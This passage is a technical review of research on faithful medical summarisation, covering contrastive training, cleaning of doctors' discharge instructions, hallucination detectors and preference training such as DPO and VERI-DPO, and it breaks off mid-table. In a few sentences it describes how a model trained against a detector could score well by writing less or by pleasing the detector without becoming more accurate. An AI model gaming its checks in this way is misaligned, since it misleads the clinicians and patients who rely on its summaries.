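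The team tested FaMeSumm on three tasks: shortening health questions from the public (1,000 training examples), summarising radiology reports (91,544), and summarising Chinese online consultations (1,346). None of these tasks is plain-language rewriting, though the consultation summaries are advice that doctors wrote for patients. The base models were PEGASUS, BART, BioBART and T5 for English, and mT5 for Chinese.

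FaMeSumm improved 23 of 26 automatic faithfulness scores. The largest gain was for BART on health questions, where the score for matching the reference's medical terms rose from 30.0 to 40.4. The vocabulary part of the training loss directly rewards this match, so the gain does not show that the model used the terms correctly.

The doctors' verdicts are better evidence. For each of two tasks, three doctors judged 100 summaries from every model without knowing which model had written them:

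| Task | Model | Faithful according to at least two doctors | Faithful according to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | GPT-3 | 60 | 37 |
| Health questions | PEGASUS | 71 | 54 |
| Health questions | PEGASUS with Cao and Wang's method | 70 | 59 |
| Health questions | FaMeSumm, all references treated as faithful | 73 | 60 |
| Health questions | FaMeSumm | 76 | 66 |
| Consultations | mT5 | 82 | 77 |
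| Consultations | mT5 with the vocabulary term only | 84 | 81 |
| Consultations | FaMeSumm | 89 | 83 |

FaMeSumm came first on both tasks, but a lead of five or seven summaries in 100 could be due to chance. The comparison with GPT-3 is weak because the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on only ten examples. The automatic metrics would have been a poor substitute for the doctors. On FaMeSumm's health questions, the entailment metric SummaC had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the doctors' judgements, and QuestEval had one of 0.07.

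Part of the improvement may come from copying. One person asked how long to wait before returning to work after a positive COVID-19 test. Cao and Wang's method turned this into a question about the incubation period, whereas FaMeSumm repeated the person's words almost exactly. In a Chinese consultation, FaMeSumm kept an important "not" that mT5 had lost, again by copying a sentence from the source. This is not surprising, because source sentences make up at least half of a typical faithful set. Copying is less useful for a hospital note than for a patient's question.

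### Which contrasts help

Adams's doctoral thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), compared many ways of building sets of contrasting summaries, whereas FaMeSumm used only one. The experiments first appeared in Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* They used three kinds of long text: notes from a hospital stay, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. The base model, PRIMERA, had already been fine-tuned in the ordinary way on each kind.

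The FaMeSumm team prepared 66 candidate summaries for every source. Six were faithful (the reference and five paraphrases by GPT-3). The 60 unfaithful ones were copies of the reference with swapped names and numbers or with phrases that another model had filled in. Only four candidates fit in a 40 GB graphics card's memory at once, so the team had to choose which two faithful and two unfaithful ones to use.

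They also built sets for relevance, meaning how closely a summary matches the reference in content. These contained four model-written summaries, ranked by ROUGE and BERTScore. For each pair in which summary i ranks above summary j, the loss is

max(0, f(j) − f(i) + (j − i) × margin)

where f is the average log-probability per word. If the best summary has an f of −0.50, the third-best has −0.45 and the margin is 0.001, the loss is 0.052. It reaches zero only when the model finds the better summary more probable by at least 0.002. Unlike FaMeSumm's loss, this one acts directly on the probability of writing each summary.

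Chemists then marked errors in the abstracts that three models wrote for 25 chemistry papers, and ranked the abstracts by relevance. The automatic scores are changes from ordinary fine-tuning, in standard deviations:

| Chemistry model | Relevance score | Faithfulness score | Errors per abstract | Average relevance rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 0 | 3.24 | 2.04 |
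| With relevance sets | +0.08 | −0.04 | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| With faithfulness sets | −0.23 | +0.22 | 1.90 | 2.12 |

Faithfulness training removed about 40% of the errors but made the abstracts slightly less relevant. In the example Adams prints, the most faithful abstract was also by far the shortest, and the chemist found that it gave only a limited account of the paper. A shorter text has fewer places for errors, so without error rates per sentence, it is hard to say how much of the improvement might simply reflect shorter abstracts.

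The trade-off may be avoidable. When Adams and colleagues chose relevance sets in which the more relevant summaries were also more faithful, relevance and faithfulness scores both improved on average in all three fields.

Faithfulness training helped most on hospital notes, where the references contain many unsupported statements. The average gain was 0.24 standard deviations for hospital notes, compared with 0.07 for chemistry and 0.09 for biomedicine. Adams also tried automatically rewriting references that contain unsupported statements.

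On average, "hard" sets improved faithfulness most. They paired unfaithful summaries the model was likely to write with faithful ones it was unlikely to write. Their average gain was 0.18, compared with 0.08 for "easy" sets with the opposite pairing, plausibly because a model has little to learn from errors it is unlikely to make. But the advantage came from the two datasets of research papers. On hospital notes, hard and easy sets gave almost the same gain (0.174 and 0.177), and most other selection rules did better. Choosing faithful examples that copied heavily and unfaithful ones that copied little brought no extra benefit. Adams and colleagues describe their findings as trends rather than causes, because changing one property of a set usually changes others.

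### Faithfulness falls as summaries get longer

In the same experiments, the faithfulness score correlated at −0.75 with summary length. When Adams scored each sentence separately, faithfulness rose slightly up to the third sentence and then declined. Clinicians who checked 29 hospital-stay summaries written by another model also found a larger share of errors in later sentences. These summaries tend to start with diagnoses and end with instructions for after discharge, which may simply be harder to get right. Either way, errors are more frequent in the part of the summary where patients find the instructions they have to follow.

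Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found the same decline in newer models. They split each summary into single facts, scored each fact with an entailment metric, and compared scores across five equal parts of the summary. For Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia articles of about 8,000 tokens, the score was 0.76 in the first part and 0.61 in the last. On biomedical papers, it fell below 0.5 by the end of 45-sentence summaries. The metric compares each fact with one source sentence at a time, so it may undervalue facts that combine several sentences.

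Mistral-7B was an exception, with little or no decline. Yang and colleagues noticed that Llama's attention to its own earlier output was nearly four times as high when writing the last sentence as when writing the first or middle one, whereas Mistral's stayed about the same. This suggests that Llama gradually relies more on its own text than on the source, though comparing two models can't establish the cause. In a separate test, summarising the source in pieces and merging the results raised Llama's score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75.

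### Errors that nobody constructed

The main weakness of contrastive training is that a model learns to avoid the errors someone thought to construct, which may differ from the errors it would actually make. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that constructed errors differed considerably from those made by news summarisers. On BBC articles, 60% of BART's errors introduced information that was not in the article, while the usual constructed errors mostly swapped names, numbers or pronouns. Detectors trained on the constructed errors did poorly on real ones. Errors also varied between news collections, so a way of constructing errors that suits one kind of text may not suit another.

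FaMeSumm's training examples have similar gaps. Stock sentences were the most common error in the team's survey, but none of the alterations used to make unfaithful summaries produces one. The English models were never trained on a sentence paired with its negation, and the Chinese models were trained only on swaps between "can" and "cannot", so neither learned from a change like "Stop taking" to "Keep taking". No alteration deletes a fact either, so the unfaithful examples would never include a summary that was wrong only because it left out the repeat X-ray. FaMeSumm still did somewhat better than its base models when doctors judged real errors, so some of what it learned does seem to carry over to them. Zhang and colleagues still want a medical practitioner to check every summary before a patient receives it.

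A model's own mistakes are a more realistic source of bad examples than constructed errors. Cao and Wang used summaries as bad examples when BART or PEGASUS had given a name or number in them a low probability. For instance, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", which was true but not in the article. On BBC articles, these summaries worked at least as well as any single type of constructed error. But a model can also give a wrong statement a high probability, particularly a stock sentence that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

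Later methods also compare a better and a worse summary of the same source. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Adams regards as essentially the same kind of training, raises the probability of the better summary relative to the worse one. The pairs can come from human choices or from a detector that checks the model's own outputs. Using a detector means that researchers don't have to think up errors in advance, as long as it can detect the ones the model makes.

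## Discharge instructions: removing unsupported facts from the training data

FaMeSumm added unfaithful summaries to the training data so that a model could learn to avoid them. Another approach is to correct the reference texts that a model learns to reproduce. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, did this by hand for hospital discharge instructions. Two annotators marked every unsupported fact in 100 of these texts, and the team then compared models trained on the original texts with models trained on corrected ones.

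The texts came from MIMIC-IV, the collection of de-identified hospital records that Das and colleagues also used. Its discharge notes usually include a Brief Hospital Course, in which the doctor describes the stay for other clinicians, and discharge instructions for the patient. The team used the first as the source (552 words on average) and the second as the reference (113 words). They dropped notes whose instructions were mostly standard templates, which left 100,175 of 331,793 notes. For annotation they used a subset with short sources, to reduce the reading, and fairly long instructions, to give annotators more to check.

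### Why doctors' instructions contain unsupported facts

The annotators found 286 hallucinations in the 100 doctors' texts. They labelled 271 as unsupported, 15 as contradicted and none as medically wrong.

The 286 unsupported facts are not necessarily mistakes, because the doctors had information that the annotators didn't. A doctor writing discharge instructions has the whole record, has talked to the patient, and may have changed the plan that morning. The annotators saw only the Brief Hospital Course, since reading a patient's entire record for every text was impractical. If a doctor correctly copied a dose from another part of the record, the annotators would still have marked it as unsupported. De-identification also removes information, since MIMIC-IV has blanks in place of names and dates. *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient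 Summaries* (2025), the team's data release, uses "hallucinations" for the models' output and "unsupported facts" for the doctors' additions.

A longer source would support more of these facts, but probably not all of them. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split 200 discharge summaries written by doctors into 33,522 facts and look for each one in the notes from the same hospital stay. The model found support for only 18.8% of them. These summaries were for clinicians rather than patients, and the check was strict, because every detail of a fact had to appear in the notes. Much of the rest was probably about decisions made at discharge, such as new prescriptions and follow-up plans, that nobody had written down earlier.

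If the references often give doses that the sources lack, a model trained on them learns to make up doses, as the Cochrane models did with search dates.

### Eleven labels for errors

The annotators marked the shortest stretch of text that they would have to replace to make the statement correct, and gave it one of eleven labels:

| Label | Example of marked text | Number in 100 doctors' texts |
|---|---|---|
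| Unsupported condition | A broken collarbone that the source never mentions | 52 |
| Unsupported procedure | A filter placed in a vein | 19 |
| Unsupported medication | A dose, route or frequency that the source does not give | 34 |
| Unsupported time | Wearing a sling for "the next 6 weeks" | 35 |
| Unsupported location | A clot in the "right" leg, when the source gives no side | 29 |
| Unsupported number | A pacemaker rate of 50, when the source gives no rate | 7 |
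| Unsupported name | A hospital department that the source does not name | 18 |
| Unsupported word | Going home with a "drain" in place; also any error of mixed type | 76 |
| Unsupported other | A last resort | 1 |
| Contradicted fact | A pacemaker rate of 50, when the source gives 40 | 15 |
| Incorrect fact | Permission to drive after a seizure | 0 |

Annotators accepted general medical knowledge and advice that the source did not contain, such as "Please take your medications as prescribed." They also accepted simplifications that stayed close to the source and helped the patient. In the invented discharge summary, they would have accepted "an infection of the lungs" and marked the bad cold as an unsupported condition. They would not have marked the missing X-ray appointment, because the labels cover only what a text contains. The team counted missing facts separately.

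The count of 15 contradictions is probably too low, because annotators had to choose the label higher on the list when two seemed to fit, and "contradicted fact" is second from the bottom. Several of the guideline's examples of unsupported facts conflict with the source. One, classed as an unsupported condition, reports no blood clots in the leg when the ultrasound had found one. Another tells the patient to limit their use of stairs when the doctors had encouraged movement.

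### How long the labelling took and how well the annotators agreed

Two sixth-year German medical students, both co-authors, annotated the texts. Each took about 18 minutes per doctor's text and 12 per model summary, with five summaries for each source. Including time spent resolving disagreements, the 100 doctors' texts took each annotator 36 hours.

The two students often found different things. Of the 286 final annotations, both students had independently found 155, and they had given the same label to only 99 of those. One student alone found 84 and the other alone found 47. If they worked independently and all the unsupported facts were equally easy to find, they would both have missed roughly 84 × 47 ÷ 155 = 25 more. Some facts are harder to spot than others, so the real number is probably higher, and some unsupported facts will have stayed in the corrected texts.

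### What the corrections changed

The team then replaced each marked fact with something useful from the source or, where nothing suitable existed, deleted it. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B, an open model, on the 100 original pairs and another on the 100 cleaned pairs. They did not fine-tune GPT-4. Instead they put five original or five cleaned examples in its prompt, or none at all. Each of the five set-ups then wrote patient summaries for the same 20 new sources, and the same two students labelled the results without knowing which model had written which. These are the averages per summary:

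| Model | Examples | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Jargon terms | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 151 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 159 |
| GPT-4 | none | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 165 |

Cleaning the training data cut Llama's hallucinations by 40%, and the summaries did not become shorter or leave out more. The only apparent drawback was more jargon. The team's corrections often added facts from the Brief Hospital Course, which is written for doctors, and this may have made the reference summaries slightly more technical.

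But 20 sources is a very small sample. Llama's totals were 52 hallucinations before cleaning and 31 after, and the number per summary varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.39 for the original version and 1.99 for the cleaned one. Treating the two sets of summaries as independent, the difference of 1.05 has a standard error of

√(2.39² ÷ 20 + 1.99² ÷ 20) ≈ 0.70

so the improvement is only about 1.5 standard errors, which could be chance. Both versions summarised the same sources, and a paired comparison might give a clearer answer, but Hegselmann and colleagues did not report one. By the same calculation, the rise in jargon is about 1.9 standard errors, so the evidence for the cost is slightly stronger than the evidence for the benefit. GPT-4's improvement from 0.70 to 0.40 is a difference of six hallucinations in 20 summaries, and the team themselves call it marginal.

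The breakdown by error type makes the Llama result more believable. Two types that were common in the doctors' texts fell, unsupported conditions from 16 to 7 and unsupported medication facts from 9 to 1. Contradicted facts rose from 3 to 4, which fits Devaraj and colleagues' suggestion that models introduce such errors themselves.

The team illustrate the difference with an invented note about a woman with heart failure, pneumonia and diabetes. In the note, a colleague suggested increasing her metformin, a diabetes drug, after discharge, and her primary care doctor was to adjust her diabetes medicines. The note gives no dose. Llama trained on the original texts generated the instruction "You should also increase your Metformin to 1000mg twice a day." That is an ordinary dose, so neither the patient nor a hurried doctor would have much reason to question it. After training on the cleaned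 texts, Llama generated instructions to keep taking her medicines as before and to see her doctor about the diabetes drugs.

The cleaned version still had errors. Both versions described her as continuing antibiotics at home, although the note describes a five-day course and she left on the fifth day. The cleaned version also used the terms "diuretics" and "in the setting of pneumonia", where the other mentioned medicines to remove fluid.

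### ROUGE preferred the models that experts liked least

Hegselmann and colleagues also compared automatic scores with expert ratings. They added LED to this comparison, an older and much smaller model that can process long texts, and fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of the doctors' original instructions. LED scored highest, at 29.9, on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an output shares with the reference. Llama 2 70B scored 26.2, GPT-4 with five examples 22.0, and GPT-4 with no examples 21.5.

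The two students rated summaries of the same 20 sources from 1 to 5 and put the models in roughly the opposite order. GPT-4 was clearly best on all five scales: coverage of key facts, consistency with the source, simplicity, fluency and coherence. Llama and LED scored similarly on most scales, but Llama's median for consistency was 4 and LED's was 3. The doctors' own instructions also had a median of 3 for consistency, because the students again judged them against the Brief Hospital Course alone.

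In this comparison, Llama and one version of GPT-4 had learned from examples that the team had cleaned and polished, which may have raised their ratings. This can't explain why GPT-4 without examples was also rated highly, despite coming last on ROUGE-L.

LED had been trained on the most doctors' texts and imitated them most closely, including their habit of adding facts from elsewhere. This imitation raises ROUGE scores. Dua and colleagues measured the effect by calculating how far each generated summary agreed with the doctor's, separately for facts that the notes supported and facts that they did not. For summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.10 with agreement on supported facts and 0.49 with agreement on unsupported ones. The pattern was similar for a medical model (0.21 and 0.42). A developer who chose models by ROUGE on such data would tend to favour those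 that guess facts the doctor knew but the notes did not support.

### Why matching medical terms fails

A program that could find unsupported facts would save people from labelling them by hand, which took 36 hours for 100 texts. The team tested two approaches on their labelled data. The first used MedCAT, which recognises medical terms and links each one to an entry in a standard vocabulary, so that different names for a disease count as the same concept. Any concept in the summary that did not occur in the source counted as a hallucination. In the second, the team gave GPT-4 the labelling guidelines and had it mark the errors.

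| Detector | Doctors' texts: F1 | Generated summaries: precision | Generated summaries: recall | Generated summaries: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCAT | 10.2 | 3.4 | 20.3 | 5.8 |
| MedCAT, also matching terms of similar meaning | 10.7 | 3.9 | 19.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 | 20.4 | 13.0 | 21.5 | 16.2 |

All figures are out of 100, and a detector got partial credit when the text it marked overlapped with the students' annotation. On the generated summaries, MedCAT missed four out of five errors, and about 97 of every 100 flags it raised were false alarms.

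Term matching misses some errors and flags some correct text. Many errors contain no medical term. In the generated summaries, 39% of the hallucinations were labelled "unsupported word", as when Llama called the woman's pneumonia "mild", and MedCAT found only 6% of these. Other errors use terms that do occur in the source. The invented metformin dose and "Keep taking lisinopril" would both pass because the note mentions both drugs. Like other checks against the source alone, term matching can also flag a good explanation as an error.

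GPT-4 did better but still missed almost four in five errors. Its score looks less poor when compared with the students' agreement with each other. When the team scored one student's annotations of the generated summaries against the other's, the F1 was only 44. Lamarche and colleagues later used the same 100 generated summaries for the easier task of deciding whether a summary contains any error.

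### Rewriting references automatically

Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, had already tried to correct references without human labour, for about 45,000 training examples from MIMIC-III, an earlier collection from the same hospital. The source was all the notes from a patient's stay, and the reference was the Brief Hospital Course, the same kind of text that Hegselmann and colleagues treated as the truth about the patient. It was no cleaner than the discharge instructions, since by an automatic check 59% of its sentences were not fully supported by the earlier notes.

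Their method has four steps:

1. Match each reference sentence with up to five similar sentences from the notes. Count it as supported if all its medical terms occur in the notes and its BERTScore precision against the matched sentences is at least 0.75.
2. Have a model corrupt the supported sentences, by swapping medical terms and rewriting parts of the text.
3. Train a second model to turn the corrupted sentences back into the originals, using the matched notes.
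4. Apply this second model to the 595,300 unsupported sentences. It writes ten versions of each, and the one that best passes an automatic check of support replaces the original.

The team then trained summarisation models on different versions of the references. One clinician, who did not know which model had written which summary, rated the results for 10 patients from 1 to 5:

| References | Medical terms not in the source | Supported reference terms covered | Consistency | Fluency | Coherence |
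|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% | 1.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Poorly supported references dropped | 18.4% | 46.9% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten | 5.6% | 57.1% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Dropping bad references halved the share of unsupported terms but left less training data, and fluency fell. Bakker and Kamps had a similar problem when they discarded poorly matched Cochrane pairs. Rewriting the references kept all the data, and the model covered more of the supported facts. Coherence fell, possibly because the method rewrites each sentence without considering the sentences around it.

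The drop from 36.8% to 5.6% probably overstates the improvement, because the measure counts unmatched medical terms and the team had used the same kind of matching to choose which sentences to rewrite. The clinician saw a much smaller difference, rating consistency at 3.2 for dropping references and 3.5 for rewriting them.

The paper's main example shows an error that term matching can miss. The original sentence described a woman receiving two cough medicines that the notes don't mention. The rewritten sentence leaves them out and describes her as arriving on the ward "on BiPAP", a machine that helps a patient breathe through a mask. BiPAP does appear in the notes, so the team present the sentence as supported. But according to the notes, the emergency staff had taken her off it before the transfer, so the correction replaced an unsupported statement with one that the notes contradict.

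### When cleaning is worth the cost

Cleaning hardly seems worthwhile for GPT-4. It made 8 errors in 20 summaries with five cleaned examples and 9 with no examples. Without examples, it also left out the fewest key facts and used the least jargon. Labelling five examples takes each annotator less than two hours, but the benefit is also small. A hospital that can use a strong general model may do just as well without giving it any doctors' instructions as examples.

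Cleaning matters more for a hospital that fine-tunes a smaller model, perhaps to keep records on its own computers or to follow a house style. Uncleaned references can make such a model hallucinate more than it did before training. On the same task, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on doctors' references raised its hallucinations from 29 to 57. Hegselmann and colleagues did not test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether training on cleaned texts was better than no training. Even when trained on cleaned texts, Llama 2 had more than three times as many hallucinations per summary as GPT-4 prompted without examples.

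Newer models have made automatic cleaning more practical. Hospitals now collect many of the corrections that clinicians make to notes drafted by a language model, and Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied these corrections in *Actionable Feedback*. From 30,000 consultations, they estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change unsupported by the model's input. Real edits are confidential, so for their training experiment they used GPT-5.5 to make similar edits to MIMIC-III hospital courses. GPT-5.5 also judged which edits the earlier notes supported, and the team undid the unsupported ones.

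Nurse practitioners compared the resulting summaries for 10 patients with those from the model before fine-tuning. After training on all the edits, the summaries were less well supported by the notes for 8 of the 10 patients. After training on the filtered edits, they were at least as well supported for 9. In one check, the filter agreed with clinicians on only 78% of edits. A false alarm does less harm in training data, where it removes one useful sentence, than in a finished summary, where it could remove an instruction the patient needs. The models' output became steadily better supported as the team removed more of the unsupported edits.

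Deleting an unsupported fact from a reference is not always the best correction, though. A patient needs to know the dose of a medication, but if the doctor took it from a medication list that is missing from the model's source, a model trained on cleaned references learns to leave it out. The alternative is to include the list in the source. Hegselmann and colleagues also released a version of their data in which the source is everything in the discharge note before the instructions, about 2,100 words on average, but they did not test whether using this longer source reduced hallucinations.

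## Preference training guided by hallucination detectors

Supervised fine-tuning needs references that are good enough to copy, and doctors' discharge instructions often aren't. Preference optimisation can work without references, because a model can learn from pairs of its own summaries, with a detector helping to choose the better one. But detectors for medical text are poor, and a model might learn to score well on the detector without becoming more accurate.

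### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. DPO trains directly on the pairs, with this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ) ] )

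Here x is the source, y_w the preferred summary and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a summary, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less probable a summary has become. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the difference between the log-ratios, scaled by β, to a number between 0 and 1.

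At the start, both log-ratios are 0, so the loss is −ln σ(0) = −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the preferred summary's log-ratio by 2 and lowers the rejected summary's by 3. With β at 0.1, the bracket becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the loss falls to 0.47. The preferred summary is about seven times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable.

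With β at 0.5, a gap of only 1 between the log-ratios would give the same loss of 0.47, so a larger β tends to keep the model closer to its frozen copy. Training also gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The weight of each update includes σ of the reversed difference, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 after the change above. It would be 0.62 if the gap had moved the same distance in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

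The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the preferred summary's log-ratio fell by 1 and the other's by 6, the loss would still be 0.47, even though the model had become less likely to write either summary. As with the unlikelihood penalties on Cochrane reviews, the formula doesn't control which other outputs become more likely instead.

### From flagged summary to training pair

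Seethakantha and colleagues used DPO in May 2026 on the task and test data of Hegselmann and colleagues, in which a model turns the Brief Hospital Course into discharge instructions. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B. They built each training pair as follows:

1. The model writes a summary.
2. A detector marks the passages that it finds doubtful.
3. The model rereads the source and revises the summary. It removes or corrects marked passages that the source does not support, and keeps those that turn out to be accurate. It also adds any important information that is missing.
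4. The detector checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing or reaches a fixed limit.
5. The revised summary becomes the preferred one and the first draft the rejected one.

The team tried two detectors. MedCAT flags medical terms that are not in the source. The other, which they call MedAlign, is a language model prompt with error labels and examples that closely match Hegselmann and colleagues' guidelines. They also tested revision with no training afterwards.

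Clinicians who did not know which system had written each summary counted the hallucinations and rated quality from 1 to 5:

| Method | Hallucinations | Consistency | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompting | 36 | 3.55 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.08 |
| Llama, prompting | 29 | 4.08 | 4.05 | 3.83 | 3.23 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 57 | 3.03 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 3.03 |
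| Llama, revision without a detector | 31 | 3.85 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Llama, revision with MedCAT | 25 | 4.08 | 4.58 | 4.55 | 4.13 |
| Llama, revision with MedAlign | 22 | 4.13 | 4.53 | 4.48 | 3.95 |
| Llama, preference training with MedCAT | 15 | 4.40 | 4.05 | 4.28 | 3.90 |

Preference training cut Llama's hallucinations by 48% compared with prompting. Fluency stayed the same, while coherence and relevance improved. In Hegselmann and colleagues' protocol, the relevance rating depends on how many key facts a summary covers, so the model does not seem to have reduced its errors by leaving out key facts. Revision with MedAlign produced more fluent text but left 22 errors. It also needs several rounds of checking and rewriting for every patient, whereas the trained model writes its summary in one pass.

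GPT-5's summaries contained more hallucinations than the much smaller Llama's, possibly because they contained more statements overall. Their far higher relevance scores point to this, but the team did not report summary lengths.

The team did not report readability either, which is a serious gap for patient summaries. For the revisions, they prompted the model to keep a professional tone and to prefer the source's exact terms. The preferred summaries may therefore have contained more jargon than the drafts, in which case DPO would have trained the model to use more of it. Hegselmann and colleagues saw jargon increase when they cleaned their training data.

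### Why doctors' texts nearly doubled the errors

The breakdown by type shows where the errors came from:

| Error type | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Revision, no detector | Revision, MedCAT | Revision, MedAlign | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
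| Other unsupported content | 10 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Contradicted fact | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 57 | 31 | 25 | 22 | 15 |

After supervised fine-tuning on the doctors' instructions, errors of unsupported content rose from 21 to 50, while contradicted facts barely changed. Nearly all the problems that Hegselmann and colleagues marked in the doctor-written references were also unsupported facts. The model seems to have learned to add the kind of detail that doctors take from elsewhere in the record.

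The fine-tuned model's consistency rating of 3.03 is also close to the median of 3 that Hegselmann and colleagues' raters gave the doctors' own texts. The model took on the doctors' style as well, and its fluency and coherence ratings rose by about half a point each. Judging the two versions only by how well they read would therefore favour the fine-tuned one, which had twice as many errors.

### Why contradictions may have stayed at eight

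Preference training reduced unsupported conditions from 8 to 3 and all unsupported content from 21 to 7. Contradicted facts, such as "Keep taking lisinopril", stayed at 8, so they made up more than half of the remaining errors. These errors are often the most dangerous for a patient.

This result is odd, because revision with MedCAT left only one contradicted fact, and the training pairs came from the same process. If the training notes resembled the test notes, many of the pairs must have included a corrected contradiction. Seethakantha and colleagues offer no explanation. Perhaps a model can avoid most unsupported content by following a general rule, such as omitting a dose unless the note gives one. Each contradiction is a separate misreading of a note, which a rule about omission doesn't prevent. Revision also lets the model compare its draft with the source, a step the trained model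 doesn't have.

### How a weak detector can help

MedCAT missed four out of five errors in Hegselmann and colleagues' generated summaries, and nearly all of its flags were false alarms. Surprisingly, training on preference pairs built with it led to the lowest error count in the study.

A MedCAT flag only makes the model compare a passage with the source again, and the model can keep the passage unchanged. A false alarm therefore does little harm if the model reads the source correctly. The model is also instructed to write a summary that agrees fully with the source, so it can correct errors that MedCAT missed, such as the reversed lisinopril instruction.

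Rereading alone might account for the whole effect. Revision without a detector left 31 errors and revision with MedCAT left 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Without a detector, contradicted facts fell to 2 but unsupported medication facts rose from 1 to 6, perhaps because the prompt asked for missing medications and nothing directed the model to doubtful passages. The team did not run preference training on pairs from revision without a detector, so MedCAT's contribution is unknown.

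### A test set of 20 notes

Hegselmann and colleagues counted errors in generated summaries of only 20 source notes. If errors occurred independently, the drop from 29 to 15 after preference training would have a standard error of about √(29 + 15) = 6.6, making it 2.1 standard errors. But errors cluster in certain summaries. In their counts for Llama 2, the variance was more than twice the mean, and similar clustering here would make the drop only about 1.4 standard errors. With the same adjustment for clustering, the rise from 29 to 57 after supervised fine-tuning is about 2 standard errors, so the evidence that training on doctors' texts adds errors is somewhat stronger than the evidence that preference training reduces them. A paired comparison on the same notes could change both figures.

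The main results also include only the better detector for each method. If the team chose it by its results on these 20 notes, the figures slightly overstate how well each method works.

Preference training had mixed results on two smaller models, this time with one clinician counting hallucinations. The count halved for Llama-3.2-3B, from 26 to 13, but fell only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B. With ordinary prompting, Gemma had as few hallucinations as the larger Llama had after preference training. Choosing a different base model may therefore help as much as preference training, though the counts for these two models come from different annotation procedures.

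### VERI-DPO: preventing improvement by saying less

A model trained only to reduce detected errors could improve its score by writing less. A summary such as "You were treated in hospital and can now go home" gives a detector almost nothing to flag. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERI-DPO, a method designed to prevent this. The study also trained Llama-3.1-8B, but to write the Brief Hospital Course, which is for clinicians.

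They began with 100 patients from MIMIC-III and 13,070 claims that clinicians had compared with the patients' records. On these labels they fine-tuned a medical model to act as a verifier. For each claim, the verifier gets relevant passages from that patient's notes and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do not address it. (The team's label for a contradicted claim is "Not Supported".)

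Llama then wrote eight summaries for each of 2,160 excerpts from the records of 72 patients. Each summary received a score:

U = A − 3B − 0.5C + 0.25 × min(n, 12) − penalties for repetition and boilerplate

A, B and C are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, and n is their total. A summary with 15 supported claims, none contradicted and 2 unaddressed scores 15 − 1 + 3 = 17. A summary with 11 supported claims, 4 contradicted and 2 unaddressed scores 11 − 12 − 1 + 3 = 1.

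These two summaries could form a pair only if their scores differed by at least 2 and their numbers of claims by no more than 6. The preferred summary could have at most two contradicted claims, and the rejected one needed at least one that the verifier flagged with high confidence. This left 1,513 pairs. The verifier found an average of 0.5 contradicted claims in the preferred summaries and 4.8 in the rejected ones, though both had almost the same number of claims in total.

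Even the verifier's high-confidence flags were right only about 29% of the time, and they caught about 18% of the contradicted claims. About 8% of all claims were contradicted, which implies that the verifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the rest. A contradicted claim was therefore nearly five times as likely to be flagged as any other claim. One flag is weak evidence about a claim, but a large difference in the number of flags between two summaries is much better evidence about which is worse. Outside medicine, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) also uses DPO with imperfect signals, combining several metrics to choose the preferred summary.

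Liu and colleagues tested the method on 120 excerpts from 20 other patients. GPT-4o served as a second judge and had no part in the training:

| Method | Contradicted claims, verifier | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Characters |
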